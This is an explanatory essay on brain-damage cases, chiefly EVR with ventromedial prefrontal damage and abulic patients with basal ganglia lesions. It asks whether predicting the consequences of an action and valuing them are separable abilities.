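# Knowing the Consequences and Failing to Choose: Brain Damage, Motivation and the Separability of Evaluation

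## What is the difference between predicting a consequence and being moved by it?

People with damage to certain parts of the brain can sometimes describe the consequences of each option but cannot use that knowledge to choose sensibly, or to act at all. Neurologists see this in two main groups. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, often choose badly or deliberate endlessly. People with abulia, a severe loss of spontaneous speech, thought and action in someone who is awake and able to move, often do nothing. Both groups are relevant to whether knowing the consequences of an act and caring about them are separate abilities, so that an injury could take away one and spare the other.

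*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes the original description of EVR, a patient with vmPFC damage who could spend hours deciding where to dine. He considered each restaurant's seating, menu, atmosphere and management, drove out to see how busy each one was, and still could not choose. Mr. M, the subject of Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, had a brain tumour and spent entire days in bed. He never complained of hunger, and his wife said he would have starved without her, but he ate when his family called him to dinner.

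### Four steps in a decision

Researchers usually divide a decision into stages. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, list five. The brain represents the problem (how hungry am I, what is out there, what could I do?), puts a value on each possible action, and compares the values to select one. Afterwards it measures how good the outcome was and learns from the result. They say little about what happens between selecting an action and doing it, which is where someone like Mr. M might be stuck. Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018), in *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, place there what they call a mediating system, through which value activates the motor system towards a particular goal. Combining the two schemes, without the two stages that follow the action, gives a decision four steps.

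| Step | What it does | What a failure should look like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Works out what each option would lead to | Wrong or missing answers to "what would happen if...?"; choices that fit the mistaken forecast and improve once someone corrects it |
| Valuing | Gives each outcome a worth to this person, now | Accurate forecasts with flat or strange preferences; the same choice even after the outcome has lost its appeal |
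| Comparing | Sets the values against each other and settles on one option | Sensible ratings of each option on its own, then wavering, or choices that contradict those ratings |
| Starting and sustaining | Turns the choice into action and keeps it going | A stated preference and a correct account of what to do, then no start, or a stop halfway; normal performance when someone prompts |

These are the signs to expect if only one step failed, but real patients are harder to diagnose. EVR's wavering over restaurants could come from trouble comparing them, or from finding them all worth about the same. An examiner would have to ask him to rate each restaurant separately before concluding that he had trouble comparing them.

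Inertia is also hard to interpret, because it can come from a failure to value or a failure to start. John Locke, whom Le Heron and colleagues quote, thought that without pleasure and pain "we should have no reason to prefer one thought or action to another" and would do nothing. If Locke was right, a person could stay in bed because of a failure to value, even with an intact ability to start actions. A prompt might then work by adding something worth responding to, such as a spouse's approval. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a retired police officer with signs of both failures. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, which suggests a failure to start. He also ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites, which looks more like a failure to value.

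Rangel and colleagues warn that their stages are useful categories that may not match the brain's own. For instance, they could not say whether valuing has to come before selecting or the two run in parallel.

### World model and evaluation

Predicting draws on a *world model*, which is what a mind or an artificial network represents about how things are and what would follow from each action. *Evaluation* is the process that gives one predicted outcome more weight than another in a choice. It includes the valuing step and partly overlaps with comparing.

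For one kind of choice the split is almost literal. Rangel and colleagues describe a goal-directed system that needs two sorts of stored association, one linking actions to outcomes and one linking outcomes to their worth. Under ideal conditions the value of an action is the average worth of the outcomes it might bring:

value of action *a* = sum, over every outcome *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*)

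P is the probability of the outcome if the person takes the action, and it belongs to the world model. U is what the outcome is worth to that person at that moment, and it comes from evaluation. Suppose a restaurant offers a diner an 80 per cent chance of a fine dinner, worth 10, and a 20 per cent chance of a miserable wait, worth −5. Its expected value is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −5) = 7, which is higher than that of a dull but dependable place worth 6. A diner who lost U would still know the probabilities but have no values to multiply them by. Losing P instead would leave the diner knowing what a fine dinner is worth but unable to predict which restaurant would provide one.

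Experiments with rats can change U while leaving P the same. A rat learns that pressing a lever brings food, and then the experimenter lets it eat its fill. The lever still delivers food, so P has not changed, but U has dropped. A rat under goal-directed control stops pressing, while a rat under habitual control continues, because the habit system stores only a single value for the action, learned by trial and error, with no record of the outcome that made the action worthwhile. A pure habit therefore has no separate prediction and evaluation. This suggests another way a person could act against their better judgment, since their forecasts and values may both be sound while a habit controls what they do.

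Saying that an outcome would be bad is weaker evidence of evaluation than it seems, because "bad" can be just another fact in the speaker's world model. Scientific American quotes a retired teacher of 70, fully apathetic after brain damage, on the death of a nephew. The teacher called it "quite tragic" and said that it would once have been devastating but was now not such a big deal. The teacher classified the death correctly but did not feel grief. A patient's verdicts on outcomes therefore need to be checked against the patient's choices, willingness to work and bodily responses.

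The world model needs checking too. The same article describes Mr. M at the bottom of a swimming pool, aware that he is drowning and that a few kicks would bring him up, but later states that patients like him cannot comprehend the consequences of their inaction. Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile. To decide between them, researchers would have to ask the patient directly about consequences and score the answers.

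*Subjective value* is how much an option is worth to the chooser. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from choices, ratings, or brain signals that rise and fall with either. Messimeris and colleagues distinguish three signals called subjective value: experienced value, which arises when the chooser receives a reward; anticipated value, which is the forecast of that experience; and decision value, which compares an option's benefits and costs with those of the alternative and so guides the choice.

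The distinction matters because people can still enjoy an activity after they have lost the initiative to start it. Le Heron and colleagues print an interview with a woman with marked apathy, who said she very much enjoyed the cinema when her daughter took her. She had also given up reading, and when asked what was stopping her, she answered "Absolutely nothing", then said she supposed she couldn't be bothered. For her, experienced value seems to have survived. The interview alone does not show whether she had stopped anticipating the pleasure of a book, or still anticipated it but found the effort too great.

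### A map of the regions

The vmPFC lies at the midline, above the eye sockets. Messimeris and colleagues define it as the medial orbitofrontal cortex and the lower parts of the medial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. Its activity tracks the subjective value of many different kinds of reward, which could let a person compare a meal with a sum of money on a common scale.

The anterior cingulate cortex curves around the front of the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, so its lowest part overlaps with the vmPFC. Its upper rear part lies close to the areas that organise movement.

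The basal ganglia are a cluster of structures beneath the cortex involved in both movement and motivation. Neurons in the ventral striatum, the lower front part of the cluster, encode expected reward. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* (2026) treats it as a link between valuing options and selecting actions. Le Heron and colleagues similarly place it, with the anterior cingulate, between value and movement. The globus pallidus lies deeper and receives much of the striatum's output. Parts of it connect with the orbitofrontal cortex and the vmPFC, and *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) reports profound apathy in a patient with damage to those parts.

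The amygdala sits just in front of the hippocampus on the inner side of the temporal lobe. The amygdala helps a neutral sight or sound become a signal that something good or bad is coming. The hippocampus is crucial for forming new memories, and much of what a person can know about the likely results of an action depends on those memories.

The last group is the dopamine cells of the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. Many of them sit in the ventral tegmental area and send fibres to the ventral striatum and the anterior cingulate. Their firing rises for one or two tenths of a second when events turn out better than expected, and falls as briefly when they turn out worse. The receiving regions can learn from this signal, known as a *reward prediction error*. Slower changes in dopamine seem to regulate how vigorously a person or animal pursues a goal.

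Le Heron and colleagues advise against assigning each of the four steps to a single one of these regions, because valuation, mediation and movement probably blend into one another along gradients, and a single region probably contributes to more than one of them. Researchers also dispute whether the vmPFC represents value at all or instead represents part of the structure of the world.

### What a lesion study can show

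A lesion is an area of tissue damaged by, for example, a stroke, tumour or wound. A lesion study compares people who have damage in one part of the brain with healthy people, or with people whose damage is elsewhere.

Fellows (2012), in *Group Studies in Experimental Neuropsychology*, uses the example of a blackjack player deciding how much to bet to explain why it is useful to study people with brain damage. The player may be working out the odds, recalling recent losses and imagining how to explain another one at home, all with a pounding heart and sweaty palms. A brain scan taken at that moment would pick up regions involved in any of this, but it would not show whether the decision depends on a particular region or whether that region only speeds up the heart. Studying people with damage to the region can provide this evidence, because an experimenter can see whether their betting changes,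 or their sweating, or both.

In scanning studies, vmPFC activity tracks how pleasant people find money, snacks or music. If the region produced the pleasure, destroying it should leave people joyless, but Messimeris and colleagues found little sign of that in the lesion literature. Although one study linked vmPFC damage to lower self-reported happiness, a larger study of combat veterans with penetrating head wounds did not find greater loss of pleasure in those with damage to both sides of the region. Activity in the vmPFC therefore correlates with enjoyment but apparently isn't necessary for it.

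Lesions also help to show which abilities are distinct. In a *dissociation* (or single dissociation), damage impairs one ability and spares another. Fellows points out that one test may just be harder than the other. If choosing well is more demanding than describing outcomes, any sufficiently serious injury could impair choice first, even if both abilities rest on the same process. That explanation is much less likely in a *double dissociation*, where one group of patients fails task A and passes task B, and a group with different damage does the reverse. A double dissociation between prediction and evaluation would require some people who predict outcomes well but cannot value them, and others who value outcomes normally but cannot predict them.

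This pattern is the traditional evidence for a *module*, a part that does one job. Damage or surgery can remove or change a module while the other parts keep working. *From Action to Cognition* notes that the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who made the idea famous, argued for functional modules and never required each one to occupy its own area of the brain.

Lesion studies have well-known weaknesses. Suitable patients are scarce, so groups are small and a few unusual people can skew the results. Lesions also differ in size and cause between patients, and often spread well beyond the region of interest. Researchers can make some use of this variation by looking for the damaged area that all the impaired patients share. A newer technique, lesion network mapping, looks instead for a brain network that scattered lesions have in common. Critics have recently challenged the technique, and Cui, Zhu and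 colleagues defended it in a 2026 preprint, *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*.

Even a clear deficit leaves room for argument about whether the damaged region was necessary. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (2023) raises the question of whether a region was ever necessary if the patient recovers once the surviving circuits have adapted. Good performance years after an injury shows that the remaining brain can do the task, but the lost tissue may still have done it before the injury.

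Researchers also rarely know how patients made decisions before their injury, because hardly anyone takes a decision-making test before having a stroke or a car crash. Fellows gives the example of impulsiveness after head injury. The damage may have made the patients impulsive, or impulsive people may get into more accidents. Families can provide some information about what a patient was like before. Habib describes a university professor who used to start work at three in the morning and who, after small strokes deep in the brain, would sit silent and motionless until someone asked a question. A change that large is obvious without an earlier test score, but a slight preference for risky bets is harder to attribute to brain damage because many healthy people have one.

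## What do people with ventromedial prefrontal damage still know, and what goes wrong?

EVR, the man who could spend hours choosing a restaurant, used to run the accounts of a home-building firm and had been prudent and responsible. When he was 35, surgery for a brain tumour left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. Schneider and Koenigs report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2017) that he then lost his job, went bankrupt, saw his marriage end and had to move in with his parents. Paul Eslinger and the neurologist Antonio Damasio published the case in 1985, and *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) calls it probably the best-documented one of its kind.

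The patient Damasio calls Elliot in *Descartes' Error* (1994) is almost certainly EVR. Both had a tumour removed in their thirties, scored well on intelligence tests and lost their savings in a venture with a disreputable partner. The best evidence that they are the same man is a set of tests that Damasio's colleague Jeffrey Saver ran and published in 1991. Damasio reports the results as Elliot's, while *Impaired social response reversal* cites the same publication as work on EVR. The accounts differ over whether he ended up living with his parents or with a sibling, though he may have done both.

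### The tumour and the test scores

The tumour was a meningioma, which grows from the membranes around the brain. It started at the midline above the nasal cavities, reached the size of a small orange and pushed both frontal lobes upwards. EVR had severe headaches and trouble concentrating, and colleagues had to finish or correct his work even before the operation. The surgeons removed the tumour along with the frontal tissue it had damaged.

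On the left, EVR's damage was confined to the orbital and medial parts of the frontal lobe, roughly the vmPFC. On the right, it also destroyed white matter that connects the cortex with the rest of the brain, so a large part of the right frontal cortex no longer worked. He is the standard example of vmPFC damage, but some of his problems may have come from this wider injury.

Doctors at another institution had found no sign of brain disease in EVR and sent him for psychotherapy, which failed. He was refused disability benefits because he seemed intelligent and able to work. Damasio expected tests designed to detect frontal damage to reveal the problem, but they didn't. EVR's IQ was in the superior range, and his memory, language, attention and arithmetic were normal or better. When he had to remember groups of consonants while counting backwards, he recalled them all.

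He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and has to notice when the examiner changes the rule without saying so. People with frontal damage often keep using the old rule, and most of them cannot complete six categories in 70 sorts, as EVR did. His estimates were normal on questions such as "how many giraffes are there in New York City?", where nobody knows the answer and people have to work out a sensible figure from what they do know.

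A patient with a superior score may have scored even higher before the damage, but a loss of general intelligence large enough to ruin a career should have shown up somewhere in these tests.

### Small decisions he couldn't finish, large ones he made badly

Some of the decisions EVR had trouble with hardly mattered. *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, which retells his story, reports that he needed two hours or more to choose a restaurant. He also studied brands, prices and methods of payment before buying small items. At work he could spend an afternoon wondering whether to sort a client's documents by date, size or relevance. At other times he would start sorting, become interested in one document and read it carefully for the rest of the day.

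His large decisions were different. Messimeris and colleagues quote the 1985 report's description of his business partner as a former coworker of questionable reputation whom the company had fired. Family and friends warned EVR against him, but EVR put all his savings into the partnership and lost them. After his first divorce he quickly married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and that marriage ended too. Damasio adds that EVR did not learn from these disasters.

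Damasio suspected that EVR's lack of feeling kept him from giving different values to different options, which would make his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". This would explain part of his trouble choosing a restaurant. If every restaurant is worth about the same to him, another fact about the menu won't break the tie. But healthy people often face ties and just pick one, because they would rather eat than keep comparing. To keep comparing for two hours, EVR must also have given too little weight to the evening he was losing.

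Flat values are a less obvious explanation for the partnership. They should lead to more dithering or to random choices, but EVR committed everything he had. The prospect of ruin may have carried no weight with him, so nothing held him back once someone had proposed the deal. In that case, a failure of evaluation could produce both problems, though in somewhat different ways. The two problems may instead have come from different parts of a large injury.

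If he disbelieved the warnings and was confident that the business would succeed, he made a bad forecast, and the fault lay in his world model. If he believed them and invested even though he expected to lose the money, the fault lay in valuing. The outcome is the same in both cases, so researchers needed to test his knowledge separately.

### Saver's five tests

Eslinger and Damasio first gave EVR some ethical and financial problems to talk through. They asked whether he would steal if he needed cash and was practically certain not to be caught, and whether he would buy or sell a company's shares given their recent price. He answered much as the researchers would have. Saver then assessed his social and moral knowledge more formally with five tests.

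| Test | What EVR had to do | What the score measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Suggest what someone could do in each of four awkward situations, such as after breaking a spouse's flower pot | Number of relevant, distinct solutions, before and after prompting | No deficit compared with the control group |
| Awareness of consequences | Continue four stories about temptation, such as one in which a bank teller hands over too much money | How often he brought up the consequences of an action | Better than the control group |
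| Means-ends planning | Explain how someone reached a social goal in each of ten stories, such as making friends in a new neighbourhood | Number of effective steps towards the goal | "Impeccable", in Damasio's judgment |
| Predicting social scenes | Look at 30 cartoons and choose the likeliest outcome of each from three pictures | Number of correct choices | No different from the control group |
| Moral reasoning | Resolve moral dilemmas and justify the answer, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life | Stage of moral reasoning, from 1 to 5 | 4/5 |

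The stages in the moral test run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to reasoning about rights and the social contract (stage 5). By age 36, about 89 per cent of middle-class American men have reached the middle stages, 3 and 4, and 11 per cent have gone beyond them. EVR was on the border between the two groups.

The cartoon test is the most direct check of the five on his world model, because its answers can be right or wrong. The awareness test measures how often a person mentions consequences, and someone could mention many while misjudging how likely they are. EVR did well on both. This evidence suggests that he could predict the consequences of an action, at least when someone described the situation to him and asked.

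After listing many workable options in one session, EVR smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio concluded that the defect appeared late in reasoning, at or near the point of choice. In terms of the four steps, EVR could still predict consequences, and the impairment was in valuing or comparing them.

The tests support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Four of them required no decision about how to act. The moral interview did, but it was scored on EVR's reasons. Damasio also points out that the tests were much easier than ordinary life. Nobody in the stories reacted to a suggestion and changed the situation, so EVR never had to revise his plan. The problems were presented in words, over a short time, with little to keep in mind. He may therefore have still had the knowledge but been unable to use it fast enough in a real conversation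 or negotiation. That would be a problem with retrieving or applying knowledge, and his values could be normal.

Damasio himself mentions a similar idea as another possible cause, that a subtle weakness in working memory makes the options fade before EVR can choose one.

EVR's feelings also changed. He described his own downfall so calmly that Damasio thought he was suffering more from hearing the story than EVR was from telling it. Damasio's colleague Daniel Tranel showed EVR pictures of burning houses and people about to drown. Afterwards EVR said that subjects that had once moved him strongly no longer produced any reaction, good or bad. Damasio summed up EVR's condition as "to know but not to feel", and later built the somatic-marker theory on the idea that missing feelings caused the bad decisions.

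### Phineas Gage

Damasio thought EVR had a famous predecessor in Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through Gage's head. He survived with his speech and movement intact, but John Harlow, the doctor who treated him, described him as irreverent, profane and inconsiderate of others. Messimeris and colleagues also quote Harlow's remark that Gage would not accept $1,000 for a few pebbles from an old river bed. The refusal could reflect a failure of valuation, but Harlow wrote in the same passage that Gage misjudged sizes and sums of money, so Gage may not have grasped how much $1,000 was.

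Gage adds little to the evidence from EVR. Nobody gave him tests like Saver's. Hanna Damasio and colleagues estimated the location of his injury from his skull by simulating the likely paths of the rod through a computer model of a similar brain. They concluded that the rod had damaged part of the vmPFC, more on the left than on the right, and also other parts of the frontal lobes. Antonio Damasio thought Gage had probably lost some feeling as well, but admitted that the record was too sparse to be certain.

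### How typical is EVR?

Eslinger and Damasio called EVR's condition *acquired sociopathy*. In their understanding, a person with developmental psychopathy never learns acceptable social behaviour, whereas EVR had learned it, followed it for most of his life and stopped after his injury. Other doctors had already used the term "pseudopsychopathy" for similar patients in 1975.

The term "acquired sociopathy" makes EVR sound more dangerous than he was. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (De Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) defines sociopathy as a lasting pattern of disregarding and violating other people's rights. EVR's family suffered from his decisions, but he was the main victim of the business failure. Patients whose damage occurs in adulthood seem to follow this pattern commonly. Among more than 25 such patients seen at the University of Iowa, where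 Damasio worked, stealing and violence were unusual, and the patients mostly harmed themselves.

Some people with this damage do become aggressive. *Impaired social response reversal* describes increased aggression as frequent after damage to this region, and Schneider and Koenigs list irritability and low tolerance of frustration among its reliable effects. EVR was calm and rarely angry, but he had the other changes they list, including blunted emotion, poor decisions, inappropriate social behaviour and difficulty pursuing goals.

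Damasio found poor decisions together with flat emotion in all 12 patients he had studied with similar damage. His sample may not be typical, because people who are struggling badly are more likely to reach a specialist than people who have gone back to work. Other researchers' results are less consistent. In one study that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients with vmPFC damage had normal emotional responses when researchers tried to change their mood, and were more prone to negative feelings than other people.

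The full syndrome of acquired sociopathy is rarer than EVR's fame suggests. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched the literature up to April 2018 and found only 85 cases, 48 with damage to both hemispheres and 37 with damage to one. Of the 26 people with damage only on the right, 25 were male. They also cite patients with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who showed no sociopathy, and a few whose behaviour improved. Because they chose the 85 cases for antisocial behaviour, the survey can't show what share of people with vmPFC damage develop it.

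EVR's endless deliberation also looks unusual among patients with vmPFC damage. Messimeris and colleagues report that these patients tend to choose less consistently than healthy people, but that the effects are small and the patients can still decide readily. However, the choices in those experiments are usually simple and between two options, whereas EVR's worst delays came when he could always look for more information.

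Less structured tests better capture EVR's difficulties. In the multiple errands test, a person goes to a shopping centre with a list of errands and has to organise the trip while keeping to certain rules. Three patients with frontal damage were inefficient and broke the rules. A later study compared nine patients who had vmPFC damage on both sides with people who had damage elsewhere or none, and linked the poor performance specifically to the vmPFC. EVR had similar trouble at the office, where he could do each part of the job but lost track of the whole.

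His excellent knowledge may be less typical. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* argues that claims of intact social knowledge rest on single cases or very small samples. Later group studies have found patients who, unlike EVR, think of fewer workable options than healthy people do. EVR's case therefore shows that a person can retain a great deal of social knowledge and still decide badly, but not that most people with vmPFC damage are like him.

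### When the damage comes in infancy

EVR had 35 years to learn how people behave before his operation, but two people in de Oliveira-Souza and colleagues' survey had almost no time to do so. A girl was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and a boy had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months. Both seemed to recover well.

By the age of three the girl hardly responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole, lied and fought, and treatment programmes did not help. The boy had milder problems at school, but after leaving he ran up large debts, stole, and could not keep a job. Neither showed guilt. Both grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings were well adjusted, so a bad upbringing is an unlikely explanation.

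Researchers at Iowa tested them at 20 and 23. Their general intelligence was normal, as EVR's was, but their social and moral reasoning was poor. They came up with few solutions to conflicts and gave little thought to how a decision would affect others. Their moral reasoning was typical of ten-year-olds and mainly about avoiding punishment. Patients injured as adults did far better on this kind of test.

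People may therefore need evaluation to acquire some kinds of knowledge, even if they can keep that knowledge without it later. Suppose a child takes a toy, sees the other child cry and gets scolded. A child who is upset by the crying and the scolding has much more reason to remember what led to them and work out how to avoid them than a child who feels little about either. The Iowa researchers similarly proposed that early damage to the brain's control of reward and punishment could prevent a person from learning social rules that depend on them. EVR would have learned those rules while his evaluation still worked.

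If that is right, the world model and evaluation could be separable in an adult and still depend on each other during development. It would also explain why good parenting helped so little, since the parents could supply the lessons and punishments but not the reaction that normally makes a child learn from them.

The results could have other explanations. The girl spent much of her adolescence in treatment facilities and had few friends, so she may have had less opportunity to learn. The two might also have scored poorly out of indifference rather than ignorance. Three of the tests counted the solutions, consequences or steps that a person offered, and someone who doesn't care about an imaginary quarrel may not offer many. The Iowa researchers did not use Saver's cartoon test, which would have been a better check on whether the two could predict what other people would do.

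The injuries don't clearly implicate the vmPFC either. The woman had damage on both sides, including the vmPFC and the front tip of the frontal lobes. The man's damage was only on the right and extended well up the side of the frontal lobe. Both also did poorly on the Tower of Hanoi, a planning puzzle with no social content, which suggests that their difficulties went beyond reward and punishment. The researchers knew of only two earlier cases of early frontal damage that resembled these, and neither had a precise record of the injury. Testing the idea properly would require following a larger group of children from the time of their injuries, including some with damage elsewhere in the brain and some who never get into trouble.

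## What happens to people who stop starting actions?

EVR deliberated for hours and made ruinous decisions, but some people with damage deeper in the brain don't seem to try to decide at all. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* retells the case of a 19-year-old woman with carbon monoxide poisoning, whose parents left her one morning on a bench in their Corsican village. She was supposed to rest a little and then go home, but she was still there after sunset.

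### Apathy, abulia and akinetic mutism

Clinicians often place such patients on a three-grade scale, described by Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020) in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*. People with apathy, the mildest grade, still start things, state their intentions and react to major events, but less strongly and for less time than before. People with abulia are passive and slow, speak little and show little emotion. People with akinetic mutism, the most severe grade, hardly move or speak, although they are awake and their eyes follow what happens around them. On this view, abulia becomes akinetic mutism if it worsens and apathy if it improves.

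Not everyone agrees that these conditions differ only in degree. One study of 25 people with strokes in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, reported abulia in 15 and listed three others separately under "psychic akinesia". Habib thought this distinction somewhat arbitrary, since the three might just have been more severely affected. In *On the pathophysiology and treatment of akinetic mutism*, Arnts, van Erp and colleagues also treat akinetic mutism as extreme abulia. However, they cite evidence that damage to both the anterior cingulate and its connections to the supplementary motor area, which helps to organise voluntary movement, may produce a different kind of state from cingulate damage alone.

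In *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, Levy and Dubois (2006) use "apathy" for the whole range and divide it by cause. A person may fail to connect emotion with action, to work out a plan, or to activate thoughts and actions from within, which correspond roughly to trouble with valuing, planning and starting. Levy and Dubois consider the last, auto-activation deficit, the most severe form of apathy, so one clinic may call a patient abulic while another calls the same patient severely apathetic.

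### Depression, paralysis and unconsciousness

People who stop starting actions can look depressed, because they may stay in bed all day and lose interest in everything. But they report neither sadness nor much thought of any kind, whereas depressed people are usually sad and go over negative thoughts again and again. For more than seven years, Habib followed the professor who sat silent until someone asked him a question, and in that time the professor never complained or seemed bored or anxious. In a survey of British neurologists and psychiatrists that Habib cites, fewer than half thought disorders of motivation were distinct from depression.

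The two conditions are also separable in healthy people. Bonnelle, Veromann and colleagues (2015), in *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy*, found that volunteers' scores for starting actions were unrelated to their scores for loss of pleasure. But brain damage can also cause real depression. One man felt hopeless and guilty, as well as being inactive, after a methadone overdose damaged the lower part of his globus pallidus on both sides.

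Akinetic mutism can also resemble locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person is almost completely paralysed. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* notes that people with akinetic mutism usually have normal muscle tone and reflexes, and that some swat flies. Some answer a ringing telephone and talk, then fall silent again when the call ends.

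Akinetic mutism is harder to tell apart from a disorder of consciousness, because doctors assess consciousness by looking for responses. *Unconsciousness or unresponsiveness in Akinetic Mutism* describes a patient with large lesions on the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes who stayed unresponsive for a long time. Someone with akinetic mutism may fail a test of consciousness only because they can't start a response.

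### Laplane's patients

After a wasp sting in 1968, a healthy young man developed a brain disease that destroyed tissue in the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides. Dominique Laplane, a neurologist at the Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, published the case with Widlocher and other colleagues in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). They reported involuntary movements and marked compulsions, but none of the anxiety or doubt that usually accompanies compulsions. The man had a "mental vacuum", yet his intellectual and emotional capacities were almost normal. Laplane suggested that the man had lost a system that activates mental life from within.

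Baars (2002), in *Empty mind*, quotes a later paper by Laplane and Dubois about a businessman stung by a wasp, probably the same person. He did almost nothing all day and showed no interest in anybody. Later he could buy a newspaper, read it quickly and watch television, and he could play bridge at a high level when other people stimulated him. His inactivity surprised him but didn't bore him.

Another patient lay for half an hour with an unlit cigarette between his lips. Someone asked what he was doing, and he replied, "I am waiting for a light." A third stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin, but started as soon as his son told him to move.

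Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues (1989) later described eight such patients together in *Obsessive-compulsive and other behavioural changes with bilateral basal ganglia lesions*. Their brains had been starved of oxygen or poisoned, and they had become inert though their intellect was preserved. The damage seemed confined to the lentiform nuclei (the globus pallidus and the putamen, the outer part of the striatum), though two patients also had general shrinkage of the brain. Scans of seven of the eight showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex, so the damage may have affected thinking in regions that looked intact.

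Good general intelligence can hide specific problems. Habib's professor had high intellectual functioning and an intact memory, but after 50 attempts at the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which EVR passed, he still had not found the first rule. He may have had trouble with the reasoning, or he may not have come up with new rules to try, which would be another form of his inertia.

### Why does a prompt work?

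Patients need prompting for as long as a task lasts. The doctors who treated the woman from Corsica wrote that their patients' actions tended to stop without outside stimulation, but that the patients always performed correctly with enough of it. Habib adds that in some cases even prompting fails.

The man with the lawn mower apparently already had a goal and knew how to reach it, since he had put his hands on the machine. His son told him nothing new about the grass. The instruction might have triggered the movement directly, which would suggest that the man's problem was a failure to start. Alternatively, he might have cared more about pleasing his son than about mowing the lawn, which would suggest a failure to value. The speed of the effect makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

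On another day, the woman from Corsica was lying under an umbrella on a beach when the shade moved, and she stayed in the sun until she was badly burned. Scientific American describes what is probably the same case and reports that she felt the heat. If so, she could sense that something was wrong, but the discomfort did not prompt her to move the way a spoken instruction might have.

### Drive that recovered while thinking stayed impaired

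Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a patient, LD, for three years. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. He spent 15 days in a coma. When he woke, he didn't speak or start anything unless someone stimulated him. He acknowledged being ill but never complained unprompted. He said that his mind was empty and that he had no feelings, though he thought an exceptionally intense situation might produce some.

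Four months after the overdose, LD had so little initiative that he could complete only part of the testing. At about a year he developed dystonia, a disorder of sustained muscle contractions, which kept his left hand in a fist. By three years he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. He reported more thoughts and emotions, and said he was dreaming again. Between 15 and 36 months, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75 per cent. Most of his cognitive scores remained well below normal.

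| Test | Average healthy score | LD at 15 months | LD at 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with visual patterns | 100 | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal intelligence | 100 | 79 | 84 |
| Recalling words without cues | 39 | 15 | 13 |
| Recalling words, with cues where needed | 46 | 40 | 40 |
| Naming members of a category | 23 | 8 | 15 |
| Naming colours despite conflicting words | 45 | 16 | 29 |
| Sorting cards correctly | 15 | 8 | 12 |
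| Naming the rules behind card sorts | 14 | 2 | 3 |

LD recalled far more words with cues than without them, and he scored normally on part of the card-sorting test when given explicit cues. This reliance on cues looks like his earlier need for prompting, but it persisted after he had begun to start everyday activities by himself. He also still depended on other people to direct him through complex tasks. Recalling an item and getting up to go shopping may therefore rely on different kinds of self-starting.

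Some of LD's scores improved, although Riveros and colleagues call his cognitive problems stable. He named almost twice as many members of a category at 36 months as at 15, and did better on the colour test. Both tests require steady effort, so some of the improvement may have come from his better drive.

LD's lesions were mainly in the upper part of the striatum and spared most of the ventral striatum. Riveros and colleagues think the lower regions were injured but not destroyed, so motivation could recover while the cognitive functions of the upper regions could not. But both of LD's hippocampi had also shrunk, which probably contributed to his poor memory, and he had reduced blood flow in the prefrontal cortex.

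Habib describes a former travelling salesman who recovered in the opposite way. At 58 he had two small strokes in the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. His memory and abstract reasoning were impaired at first and improved over the next 12 months, but his inertia did not improve. He stayed in bed each morning until someone encouraged him to get up, and once dressed he went back to bed or sat in an armchair all day.

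Together, the two men's cases come close to a double dissociation of drive from memory and reasoning, but neither man's doctors reported testing whether he could predict the consequences of his actions.

### What people said afterwards

Habib cites a 1983 chapter by Damasio and Van Hoesen on the loss of initiative and emotional impoverishment that follow cingulate damage. Damasio later told TIME about a patient, L, who lay still and mute for six months after a fairly small stroke in this region. After recovering, she told him that she had felt absolutely no desire to speak or move. Damasio concluded that there had not been "much mind at all", rather than a mind trapped in a motionless body. Arnts and colleagues quote a patient from Damasio's work, perhaps the same woman, who was asked why she had not talked during her illness and answered that "nothing ever came to mind".

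These answers suggest that L lacked both wishes and thoughts. But they are memories of a period in which she may have remembered very little, and a person can't easily tell a thought she has forgotten from one she never had. The professor's answers avoid most of this problem, because Habib asked him immediately after each silence what he had been thinking. Each time he said he had been thinking of nothing.

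A person whose mind is empty by day may still be able to produce thoughts. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) reports that the sleep researcher Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke patients with auto-activation deficit from REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur. Even those whose minds were blank by day reported dreams.

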